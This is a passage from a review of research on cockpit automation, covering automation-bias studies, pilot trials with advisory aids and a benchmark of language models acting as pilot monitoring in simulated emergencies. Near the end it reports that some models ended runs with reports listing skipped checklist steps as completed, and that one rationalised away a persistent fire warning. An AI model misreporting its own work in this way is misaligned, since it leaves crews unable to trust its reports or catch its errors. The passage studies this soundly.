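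*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) tested this claim by pooling 18 experiments. Higher degrees of automation clearly improved routine performance and, to a lesser extent, reduced workload. But they also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely to begin when automation moved from information analysis to action selection, that is, from interpreting the situation to recommending what to do.

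This is a problem for cognitive agents because the harm begins with recommended plans, which are much of what they offer. EASA's level 1 also includes such recommendations, so two agents at that level could have quite different effects on a crew's ability to recover.

The boundary is an average from a fairly small number of experiments, and some individual results do not fit it well. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared many divisions of labour in one dynamic control task. People recovered less well from failure when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. When the machine selected the action, people had higher situation awareness and lower workload, but overall performance improved only slightly. Having person and machine generate options jointly was worse than having either do it alone. A designer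 could not have predicted all of this from the degree of automation.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

The engineer David Kaber pointed out such inconsistencies and questioned the model's usefulness for design. Wickens (2017) defended the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simpler or more elaborate versions could address some of these concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further than Kaber. In their view, simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, and the behaviour of a complex system emerges from so many interactions that nobody can predict it from experiments on simple ones. They doubt that any body of experimental data can reliably predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think researchers should instead study complex workplaces directly and derive design principles from what they find.

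In their own experiments, they varied the degree of automation for professional operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms and did not find the predicted trade-off. This matters because these operators knew the plant and did work that resembled their job, whereas laboratory participants usually learn an unfamiliar task in an hour or so. Professionals might be less affected because they work in crews, have procedures for abnormal events, and already know how the plant behaves without having to learn it from that day's displays. It may also help that many plant processes develop slowly enough for operators to catch up.

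Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the work had not properly tested the trade-off. They made five objections:

- The type of automation was unsuitable for testing the prediction.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether a gain there came at the expense of recovery.
- Its method of assessing situation awareness was inappropriate.
- The operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off.
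- The study may have had too few participants to detect an effect.

The second objection is the most damaging to a claim that there is no trade-off, because a test of a trade-off has to measure both sides. But the objections do not turn the result into evidence for the model. They leave open how well the results of 18 experiments, mainly in simpler settings, apply to a professional crew.

A decisive experiment would randomly assign professional crews in a realistic simulator to automation on either side of the supposed boundary. One group might get an analysis of the situation, and the other a recommended action as well. The researchers would measure routine performance, situation awareness, and recovery when the automation failed. The failure would have to come without warning after the automation had worked reliably for a long time, because, as Onnasch and colleagues note, such a record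 sometimes leads people to over-rely on it. A crew can be surprised this way only once, so each crew provides one good observation.

This makes the experiment expensive. Suppose that 90% of crews recover with the lower degree of automation and 70% with the higher. Researchers would need about 62 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller study that found no difference would be inconclusive. The researchers should also state in advance the largest difference they would count as no trade-off, and show that the true difference is probably smaller.

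Neither side's evidence transfers directly to airliners. Pilots resemble the control-room operators in their training and procedures, but they may have to act much sooner.

### Experts doing their own work

The choice of participants may also affect the results of newer research on automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why some studies of AI advice find automation bias and others do not. Five of the studies that found it used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Two used experts on tasks that were not part of their work. When experts did tasks like those in their jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

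Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check the advice carefully. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Many that found bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, which may encourage them to rely on advice. Counting studies also doesn't show how much bias remains among experts, and none of this work concerned aviation.

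*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. After adjustment for practice scores and other differences, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer suggested by the AI was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

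Training may explain some of this gap, but the comparison cannot establish that. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. The public did barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this difference, and cadets are not experts in identifying aircraft. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably reduced bias in both groups. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they formed a view first.

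Nearly all the professional pilots on a simulated flight followed the false fire warning, although they had reason to know better. This is the main reason not to conclude that expertise protects pilots. Experts may check advice well when they have time and can see the evidence, but react to an urgent alarm as they have practised, which would reconcile the results. If so, an agent that suggests an alternate airport during a quiet cruise should cause less bias than one that calls for immediate action. Experiments that give pilots diversion advice test part of this idea more directly.

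### Transparency

The transparent displays that Endsley recommends can improve situation awareness, but explanations do not reliably improve decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche found that in some studies, general explanations of how a model works helped people understand it and avoid over-trusting it, while in others they only added to people's workload. They suggest that such explanations are useful when people cannot easily see how a prediction follows from the data, and less necessary when people can inspect the relevant text or image themselves.

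By that reasoning, pilots need little explanation of a runway's length, which they can look up. They need more help with a landing distance calculated from the aircraft's weight, the wind, a wet surface and damaged brakes. The agent could show those inputs and how old each one is, so that a pilot could notice if it had used an outdated runway report.

Clear information about how thoroughly the developers have tested a system may also help, at least with trained users. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, AI or human, had been tested extensively as when testing was still under way. The comparable members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

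A display that is easy to read can still mislead. Mosier argues that pilots in a computerised cockpit have to analyse the readings and modes deliberately to check whether they are consistent with one another. Designers have often favoured pictures that people can take in at a glance and hidden the data needed for that analysis.

Showing a crew all the available information can also hinder them. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew of a Qantas Airbus A380 worked through a huge number of alerts after an engine failure in 2010. The system often directed them to repeat the same actions. They made progress when they stopped asking what had failed and worked out what still worked. An agent could have helped by organising the information to show what still worked, though this is harder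 to design than a display that shows more information.

### Adaptive automation

Another possible remedy is adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change during the flight. Taylor attributes the harmful effects of automation largely to designs that fix its type and level in advance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, describe adaptive automation as a proposal for keeping the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

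Ballas (1992) describes a simple case in which a pilot has two tasks, and the computer takes over one when the other becomes more difficult. Once the difficulty returns to normal, the pilot resumes both. Because the pilot does the automated task only intermittently, they have to catch up with it each time. Every return to normal is therefore a small takeover, and the interface has to show what happened while the computer was doing the task.

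There is some evidence that briefly returning a task to people helps them monitor it later. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported an experiment in 1996 that used much the same tasks as the complacency study. After about 40 minutes with the automation, participants were poor at detecting its failures. Some then did the monitored task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed it, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than people who had used the automation throughout. The experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, so it cannot show how long the benefit would last on a long-haul flight or over a career.

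Johnson (2025) accepts the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found and looks to intermediate and adaptive automation to soften it. In a cockpit, the timing of handovers would be critical. Automation that responds only to workload takes tasks away when the pilots are busy, which is also when something is most likely to have gone wrong and they most need to understand it. The ten-minute result suggests also giving tasks back during quiet periods. During cruise, an agent could return the fuel check or the choice of alternate airport to the crew for a while, then take it over again before the descent.

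## Experiments with pilots and intelligent assistants

A few experiments have had pilots work with software that proposes a plan or adapts to their mental state. These experiments are the most direct evidence on cognitive agents, but nearly all test only advice. The best-documented ones show how people respond to good and bad help in their first few hours with a system. None required anyone to take over from an agent that had stopped working.

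### Route advice around thunderstorms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer that helped them change their route in flight. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each version of the software:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route on a weather map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes.
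- In the constraints version, pilots could also set the most turbulence and rain they would accept. The computer then found the shortest route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain.

Each pilot spent about three hours on the study, half of it in training, and then worked through the same four cases.

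Automatic advice helped when a line of storms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet. The storm to the south looked smaller, but the winds there were unfavourable. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. All ten pilots with automatic advice took the better northern route.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the same software gave poor advice. It treated weather forecasts as certain, and so proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. The researchers chose this case to expose the software's brittleness, a system's tendency to fail abruptly in situations its designers did not provide for. Four of the ten pilots with automatic advice chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching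 group. With groups this small, the difference between four and one could easily be due to chance.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic advice worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots, so they did not accept the advice blindly. Several of them considered the western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then returned to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was better.

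An earlier case suggests why they didn't ask. Pilots who drew their own route around a storm had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on where they could turn back towards the destination and saw how close the turn would take them to the storm. Six of these ten pilots chose to stay further north. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted its tighter turn, usually after looking only at the national map. Both routes were reasonable that day, but the pilots who drew their own had considered that the forecast might be wrong, and most of the others had not.

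Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. They think the software's design affected which parts of the problem the pilots examined. It also affected the researchers, who had not foreseen that pilots sketching their own routes would choose the more cautious one in that case.

Planning by hand did not always produce a good route. One pilot who sketched a route considered only the nearest storms when choosing each waypoint, and arrived at the same poor eastern route without any advice. Another flew all the way around the weather and used 24% more fuel than necessary.

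*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results for 30 pilots, probably the same ones, and 27 dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. An early recommendation influenced both how people assessed the situation and how they compared the options. This supports Endsley's point that advice influences the people who are supposed to correct it.

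As with Skitka's aid, whether automatic advice is worth having depends on how often it is poor and how much harm a poor route does. Compared with sketching, it prevented four inefficient choices per ten pilots on the way to Joliet, and added three hazardous ones on the way to San Antonio. Let *w* be the share of suggestions that are poor, and suppose that a hazardous choice is *k* times as bad as an inefficient one. The gains and losses balance when:

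0.4 × (1 − *w*) = 0.3 × *k* × *w*

If *k* is 100, *w* is about 0.013, so the advice would do more harm than good if more than about one suggestion in 76 was poor. Two storms and ten pilots per group are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Assistants that step in by degrees

The German assistant CASSY flew on DLR's research aircraft ATTAS in 1994. DLR's history of the aircraft, *25 Jahre Forschungsflugzeug ATTAS* (2010), describes this as the world's first trial of such a system. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* calls the flight tests successful.

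A successful demonstration shows that the software can work on a real aircraft, but not how well crews cope when the assistant is wrong or fails. A short series of flights also cannot show how pilots would change after relying on an assistant for months.

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich describes the later assistants from Axel Schulte's group as digital crew members that leave the pilots alone while the mission is going well and intervene more strongly as a problem becomes urgent. The group has tested such assistants with pilots in its simulators and in real flight for more than two decades. In some designs the assistant is separate from the aircraft's ordinary automation, so the crew can switch it off and keep flying.

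With this restraint, pilots should get more practice than they would with an assistant that always plans first. But a good crew will rarely see the assistant intervene. When it does, the pilots may be busy and have little experience judging whether it is right. They can switch it off and return to a familiar cockpit, but they may have come to depend on its reminders.

### Choosing an airport for a diversion

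In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested the kind of advice that the agent in the hydraulic failure example would give. They asked 32 professional pilots to choose an airport for a diversion, with one of four versions of a tablet app. The pilots worked for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flying hours. All but two were first officers. Each flew alone in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, and the session took about 90 minutes, including an interview.

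All four versions had a map and a table of nearby airports, with runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. They differed in what the AI added and when:

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table only |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports, with possible problems highlighted |
| Continuous support | Possible problems highlighted at each airport | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, but no recommendations |
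| Combined | Possible problems highlighted at each airport | Up to three recommended airports, with possible problems highlighted |

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It scored each airport on every criterion, such as fuel or crosswind, and added up the weighted scores. The experiment therefore tests how pilots respond to recommendations, whatever produces them, and cannot show how often a modern AI system would make good ones.

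All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. First, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the app sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. Next, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich, and the app recommended Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to resist this recommendation, because a group of pilots they had consulted preferred to stay in Europe.

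In the last emergency, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The app recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good ground transport to Hamburg. But other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover was about to run out of space. The app had no information about traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was filling up.

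| Decision after Hamburg closed | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Rejected Hanover for other reasons only | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic significantly more often than pilots with the baseline version (p = 0.02). Part of this gap is luck, since two baseline pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. If we count only the pilots who thought of the traffic problem, the split is five to two, which could be due to chance.

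The study also does not establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations. One-sided Fisher tests on the counts of pilots who chose Hanover, each comparing a version with recommendations, give p-values of about 0.30 for continuous support and about 0.16 for the combined version. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, later wrote that continuous support led to less over-reliance. The counts differ in that direction, but they are too small to establish the effect.

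Highlights could mislead pilots and influence their choices even without a recommendation. The app marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Baseline pilots, who saw the same data without the colour, either briefly mentioned the wet runway as unimportant or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the highlights also thought it was unimportant, but found the red hard to ignore.

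The other two emergencies show why agreement with the AI is a poor measure of over-reliance. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca for the sick passenger, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Without the baseline group that had no AI, a researcher might have concluded that the recommendation had persuaded the pilots.

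### Forward and backward reasoning

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction in which pilots reasoned. In forward reasoning, the pilot starts from the situation and builds a judgement, using the aid for information. In backward reasoning, the pilot starts from a finished answer and checks it for errors. A pilot who reasons backward may check carefully but consider only the factors that the answer brings to mind.

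The heart attack scenario showed the benefit of preparing. Pilots who had used the app during normal flight had often already picked Casablanca as the place to go in an urgent situation. When the combined version then recommended it, they took this as confirmation and decided quickly. Pilots who first saw the recommendation after the emergency began had to check it, and took 82 seconds longer on average. This difference was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

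After the engine failure, all eight pilots in the recommendations group started from the app's suggestions, while most of those with continuous support came up with their own options. Pilots were faster on average with all three AI versions than with the baseline, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, probably because they used the time they saved in finding an airport to check it.

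Preparation helped less when something disrupted it. The pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to get their bearings again. When Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing near their current position, but now needed an airport near their destination. Their own plans no longer fitted the problem, so they tended to return to backward reasoning, starting from the app's suggestions.

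This limit is serious because many real emergencies interrupt pilots in the same way. An agent might help by first showing what has changed since the pilot last looked, and then recommending an airport. Nobody has tested whether this would restore forward reasoning.

The times also exclude the pilots' preparation in normal flight, because the clock started when they opened the app or switched it to emergency mode. This is reasonable for measuring how quickly a crew can respond. But the pilots in the experiment knew that an emergency was coming, whereas on airline flights almost all such preparation is for emergencies that never happen. Pilots might pay much less attention to the highlights after hundreds of flights without an emergency.

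The app let pilots edit its criteria, and a few relaxed them to try to get it to recommend the airport they already preferred. This could give them false confidence, because those who succeeded took the recommendation as confirmation even though their own edits had produced it. One pilot could not get the app to recommend the preferred airport and reconsidered the decision.

In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the app's main value was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. Seventeen liked or wanted recommendations, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Pilots were more curious about what the AI's figures included, such as whether the fuel on arrival counted the final reserve, than about how the AI worked. One pilot drew a comparison with first officers, who may agree instead of giving a second opinion if the captain names an airport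 first.

The study differed most from airline practice in having each pilot decide alone. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic in Hanover, or might have started from the same recommendation and missed it too.

Zhang and Reicherts summarise other experiments by their groups in which people became more over-reliant on an AI system as they used it repeatedly, even in short sessions spread over a longer period. People were also more over-reliant in difficult decisions, where they had little basis for disagreeing. These experiments took place outside the cockpit, so they are only a reason to test pilots for longer. Pilots in an earlier interview study said that they would not trust AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation.

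One possible answer is for people to state their own plan first. In an experiment with investment decisions, participants wrote down what they intended to buy and why, and a language model then commented on it. They had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades than when the model recommended investments. But participants were evenly split on which approach they preferred, and some found it hard work to put their reasoning into words. A pilot could state a plan first during a quiet cruise but might not have time in an emergency.

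### A language model guided by brain activity

In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that adapts its guidance to the pilot's mental state. A headset sensor shines near-infrared light into the scalp and measures changes in blood oxygen in the front of the brain. From these readings, the software classifies the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimally loaded or overloaded. A small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, then selects the format and level of detail for the next step. The formats include text, speech and a "ghost hand" that points to the right control. An overloaded pilot gets mostly visual cues for essential tasks, while an underloaded one gets more detail in more formats.

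Eight pilots, only one of whom was a Black Hawk pilot, performed nine procedures from a pre-flight checklist in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter cockpit. Each pilot completed the procedures under three conditions, in varying order: with only a checklist and error alerts, with added guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with added guidance that a language model adapted.

As intended, working memory was at the optimal level more often with the adaptive guidance than with the random guidance or the checklist alone. The adaptive guidance made no difference to attention. Perception was optimal more often with the adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone, but most often with the random guidance.

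The pilots made about 55% more errors with adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone (p = 0.02), and about as many as with random guidance. The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times, but the differences were not statistically significant. An assistant can therefore bring a pilot's measured workload closer to the supposed optimum while the pilot performs worse.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance made pilots complacent. That fits the pilots' favourable comments, but the experiment did not measure how carefully they checked their work. Poor guidance is another possible cause, because the language model kept confusing attention problems with perception problems. The prompts may also have distracted pilots from the checklist.

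The results for brain activity are less certain than their very small p-values suggest. They come from many readings of at most eight people, and technical problems made some recordings from two of them unusable. A larger group might respond differently.

The pilots never had to handle a failure of the assistant on their own, and an experimenter helped anyone who got stuck. One pilot worried that people used to such a system might panic if it failed. The session lasted about two hours, which was far too short to test this.

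### Larger trials and autonomous partners

In 2025, DLR reported several trials with larger groups of pilots. One, described in *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit*, tested an app that helps choose an alternate airport. Eleven of the 14 airline pilots said that it helped them decide more quickly, and all found it useful. Those are opinions, which may not match performance, since the pilots who praised AdaptiveCoPilot also made more errors with it. Ternus (2024) likewise found that 18 pilots in an A320 simulator were willing to use an assistant that monitored the route and suggested alternate airports, and that its interface was easy to use.

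In July, DLR (2025) announced a trial in which 19 commercial pilots used a display that assigned each pending task to the pilot or the assistant. Initial results suggested that the display could support their work. In November, DLR (2025) reported a simulator study in which 21 commercial pilots used a digital assistant called AIR-DA. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, decisions, workload and situation awareness, and asked them about trust. These measures could show whether an assistant that pilots like also keeps them informed.

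The AIR-DA study concerns two kinds of flight with smaller crews, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole way. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot is alone at the controls during parts of the cruise while the other rests. In both, the assistant would have to replace some of the checking that a second pilot does now.

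DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports the first crewed flights with the assistant from the European DARWIN project, which included simulated emergencies. An emergency elsewhere on the aircraft tests whether the assistant can help, but the researchers would have to make the assistant itself fail to test whether the crew can manage without it.

An agent that flies its own aircraft is more of a partner than an adviser. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) studied such a partnership in a computer game, with 60 university students and staff instead of pilots. Each participant controlled one aircraft, and a rule-based agent controlled another. Together they searched for targets, some of which could shoot. The participant could let the agent act on its own, set its priorities, or direct it to a particular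 point.

Before playing, one group read a six-page description of the agent, another practised with it for one round, and a third did neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people find sophisticated strategies sooner. Those who read the description found them fastest but played too cautiously to get high scores. Those who practised were more willing to experiment, though they felt they understood the agent less well. Most participants wanted to know how the agent chose targets and what it did better than they did, and had no use for the exact formulas behind its priorities.

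Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and time to experiment, which is a sensible starting point for training crews. But their participants played only four rounds of four minutes with the agent, most were regular video-game players, and they lost only points when an aircraft was lost. The study is better evidence of how people learn to use a working agent than of how they recover when it fails.

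### Which predictions these studies test

| Study | Did the agent give poor help? | Did anyone have to take over from a failed agent? | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | Yes, a poor route in one of four cases | No | About three hours, half of it training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, advice that ignored traffic in one of three cases | No | Part of a 90-minute session |
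| Wen and colleagues | Yes, the language model confused two mental states | No | Part of a two-hour session |
| Bowers and colleagues | Not by design | No, though participants could direct the agent | Four rounds of four minutes, plus practice for one group |

Bainbridge's prediction about design errors holds to the extent that such errors reached the pilots. One aid ignored the uncertainty of forecasts, and another ignored traffic and coloured a harmless runway red. The researchers chose cases that would expose the main weaknesses, so these studies cannot show how often an agent in service would make such mistakes.

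Bainbridge's prediction about judging a machine's decisions gets the most support, but for a different reason from the one she gave. She argued that operators cannot judge decisions that the machine makes better than they do. These pilots had the knowledge they needed, since they knew that summer storms are unpredictable, and five of the eight without AI thought of the traffic in Hanover. The aid made some pilots less likely to use what they knew. This is more hopeful than her explanation, because designers can change when advice appears and what pilots see beside it. Nobody has yet tested pilots with an agent that chooses airports better than they can, which is the case Bainbridge had in mind.

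The evidence on monitoring is partial. Pilots did overlook problems that the aid left out, but they encountered a bad suggestion within a few hours and knew they were taking part in an experiment. Pilots who had used a good agent for years might monitor less well.

Three predictions remain untested with cognitive agents: that pilots find it harder to take over, that they lose skills, and that they need more training as the system becomes more reliable. To test the last, researchers would have to compare crews whose agents fail at different rates and measure how much practice each group needs to stay equally good at taking over.

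Takeover would be much easier to study. Researchers could repeat the diversion experiment with an app that pilots use throughout the cruise and that goes blank just as the emergency begins. They could then compare these pilots' decisions with those of pilots who had planned with only ordinary cockpit tools.

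## Tests of language models on cockpit emergencies

In most of the experiments with pilots, the researchers chose the agent's mistakes in advance. Researchers have to test an agent alone to find out which mistakes it makes by itself and how often. A pilot working with the agent would have to catch those mistakes, but such a test cannot show whether the pilot would succeed.

### A language model as pilot monitoring

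*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of an aircraft's systems during an emergency. The model acts as pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit. It reads instruments, works out what has gone wrong, and operates switches and levers. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft, gives one instruction at the start, and never intervenes. The researchers did not have the model fly, partly because earlier studies had found that language models are poor at predicting an aircraft's path when it is changing quickly.

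The 73 tasks come from the emergency procedures in the manufacturers' handbooks for two light aircraft. The Cessna 172S has one engine and fixed landing gear, and the Piper PA-44-180 has two engines and retractable gear. The tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency and vary in details such as which engine fails and how the switches are set at the start.

The model can read the instruments and set the controls, but it cannot directly observe or change the simulator's hidden states. It has to act and then check the instruments to find out whether the action worked.

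A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal of the procedure without breaking a safety constraint. The tasks have 259 constraints in total, all based on the handbooks. For example, the model must not shut down a working engine or open the cabin vents before a fire is out. If the model breaks a constraint, the run fails even if the model later corrects the mistake. Each of 12 models attempted every task three times, for a total of 219 runs per model.

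### Success rates and repeated runs

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 59.4%, and the weakest model scored 12.3%. Results varied widely between emergencies, though some of the percentages below are based on only six runs.

| Emergency | Aircraft | Tasks | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure and restart in flight | Cessna | 10 | 73% | 100% |
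| Engine fire | Cessna | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Engine failure just after take-off | Cessna | 2 | 33% | 83% |
| Landing without engine power | Cessna | 8 | 92% | 25% |
| Electrical fire | Cessna | 10 | 47% | 0% |
| High or low voltage | Cessna | 4 | 42% | 25% |
| Engine failure and shutdown in flight | Piper | 12 | 97% | 86% |
| Engine failure during take-off | Piper | 11 | 91% | 73% |
| Emergency extension of landing gear | Piper | 3 | 44% | 33% |
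| Engine fire | Piper | 4 | 8% | 67% |
| Alternator failure | Piper | 5 | 93% | 80% |
| Propeller overspeed | Piper | 2 | 67% | 33% |

GPT-5.6-sol shut down a failed engine on the Piper almost perfectly but mishandled an engine fire on the same aircraft. A pilot who had seen only the shutdown would have had no reason to expect this. A written test would not have revealed the problem either. Two of the models scored 86.3% and 85.9% on multiple-choice questions about aviation but succeeded in 18.7% and 46.1% of their cockpit runs, respectively.

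GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53.4%. If its runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, the figure would have been much lower:

0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726 ≈ 0.38, or about 28 tasks

The model's failures cluster by task. The 60 failed runs came from 34 tasks, but about 45 would be expected if every task were equally likely to fail. This is helpful because an airline could limit an agent to the procedures it handles reliably, and pilots could learn which ones it is likely to get wrong.

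The clustering is only partial, however. Of GPT-5.6-sol's 159 successful runs, 42 were on tasks that it failed at least once. Across all 12 models, 31% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures. One successful demonstration of a procedure would therefore be weak evidence for certifying an agent to carry it out.

A more predictable model can also be less safe. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had almost the same overall success rate, but Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks, compared with 42% for Gemini. However, Qwen3.7-Max broke a safety constraint in 9.6% of its runs, while Gemini did so in 0.5%.

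Anthropic and Andon Labs found a similar gap between occasional and consistent success in *Project Pilot*, which tested whether AI models could make a drone find and follow a person in an office. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, had at least one run in ten simulations that matched the baseline on four of five sub-tasks, but its average result matched on only three. People working with AI had set the baseline. Across the models tested, average performance reached the level of the best runs about six months later.

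### Steps that go missing

For every model tested in AeroCopilotBench, failed runs were more often safe but incomplete than unsafe. In some of the incomplete runs, the model reached the critical goals but left out a later step.

Models usually seem to have been able to perform the steps they omitted. Yuan and colleagues checked whether a model that omitted a step had performed it in either of its other two attempts at the same task. Ten of the 12 models had done so in more than half of the cases, and GPT-5.6-sol had done so in 22 of 25. They also reviewed all 557 failed runs of four models whose reasoning they could read. In 54% of these runs, the model, without giving a reason, either skipped a step that it performed in another run of the same kind of emergency or changed a correct setting to a wrong one.

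No pilot took part, so the tests did not measure how noticeable these omissions would be. They are probably hard to notice, because the cockpit looks much as it should once the engine is running again and the warnings have gone. To find the missing step, the pilot would have to know the whole procedure and compare it with what the agent did. Skitka's students often missed events that their aid failed to announce, even with the gauges and map in front of them.

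The division of work makes this worse. The pilot monitoring normally catches omissions, but here the agent has that role, and the human is busy flying a damaged aircraft. The agent's report may not reveal an omission, because some models ended a run with a report that listed a skipped step as completed. A simple program that compared the switch positions with the checklist might catch many omissions more reliably than either the agent or the human.

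### When general knowledge contradicts the handbook

In 39% of the 557 failed runs, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. One such run involved an electrical fire in the Cessna. The handbook tells the crew to switch off all electrical power, including the standby battery, close the vents, and use the extinguisher. They should wait until the fire is out before opening the vents and restoring any power they need.

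The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did nearly all of this but left the standby battery armed, reasoning that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". Leaving it armed is sensible on an ordinary flight, but in the simulation it kept the fire burning. The model then checked the warning display five times, and it showed an electrical fire each time. The model decided that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents, restored the power, and ended the run with the warning still on.

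Unlike a silent omission, this was a mistake a pilot could have caught by looking at the warning display. But the pilot would have had to reject a reasonable-sounding explanation, since warning lights do sometimes stay on after a fault has gone. The pilots who received route advice around thunderstorms had shown how easily a pilot can stop looking for a better option after being given a plausible one.

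Different models also made the same mistakes. When one of the Piper's engines caught fire, three of the four models closed its cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air, although the handbook says to open it. In 29 of their 36 attempts, those three models gave the reason that closing the flap would starve the fire of oxygen. A second model checking the first might therefore add little protection, even if it came from another company.

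As models improve, errors made for a mistaken reason seem to decline more slowly than careless errors. Among the four models, the weakest had 526 failures on individual goals or constraints without a visible reason, and the strongest had 114. Failures with a visible reason fell only from 164 to 117. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks from the kinds of emergency where the models shared mistaken reasons, and in 80% of runs on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard.

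If this pattern holds, a better agent will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will come with a plausible argument. This is relevant to Bainbridge's prediction about judging a machine's decisions. To catch such a mistake, the pilot would need to know the procedure for that particular aircraft or have time to look it up, but would not need to be cleverer than the agent.

### No handbook and no captain

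The models could look up weather, regulations and performance data, but had to recall the emergency checklists from memory. A real agent would probably have access to the checklists. *LeRAAT* (2025), for instance, presents an advisory tool that combines live data from a flight simulator with passages retrieved from the aircraft's manuals. Access to the handbook should correct many of the mistakes about standby batteries and cowl flaps. It may help less with steps that a model already knows and sometimes skips.

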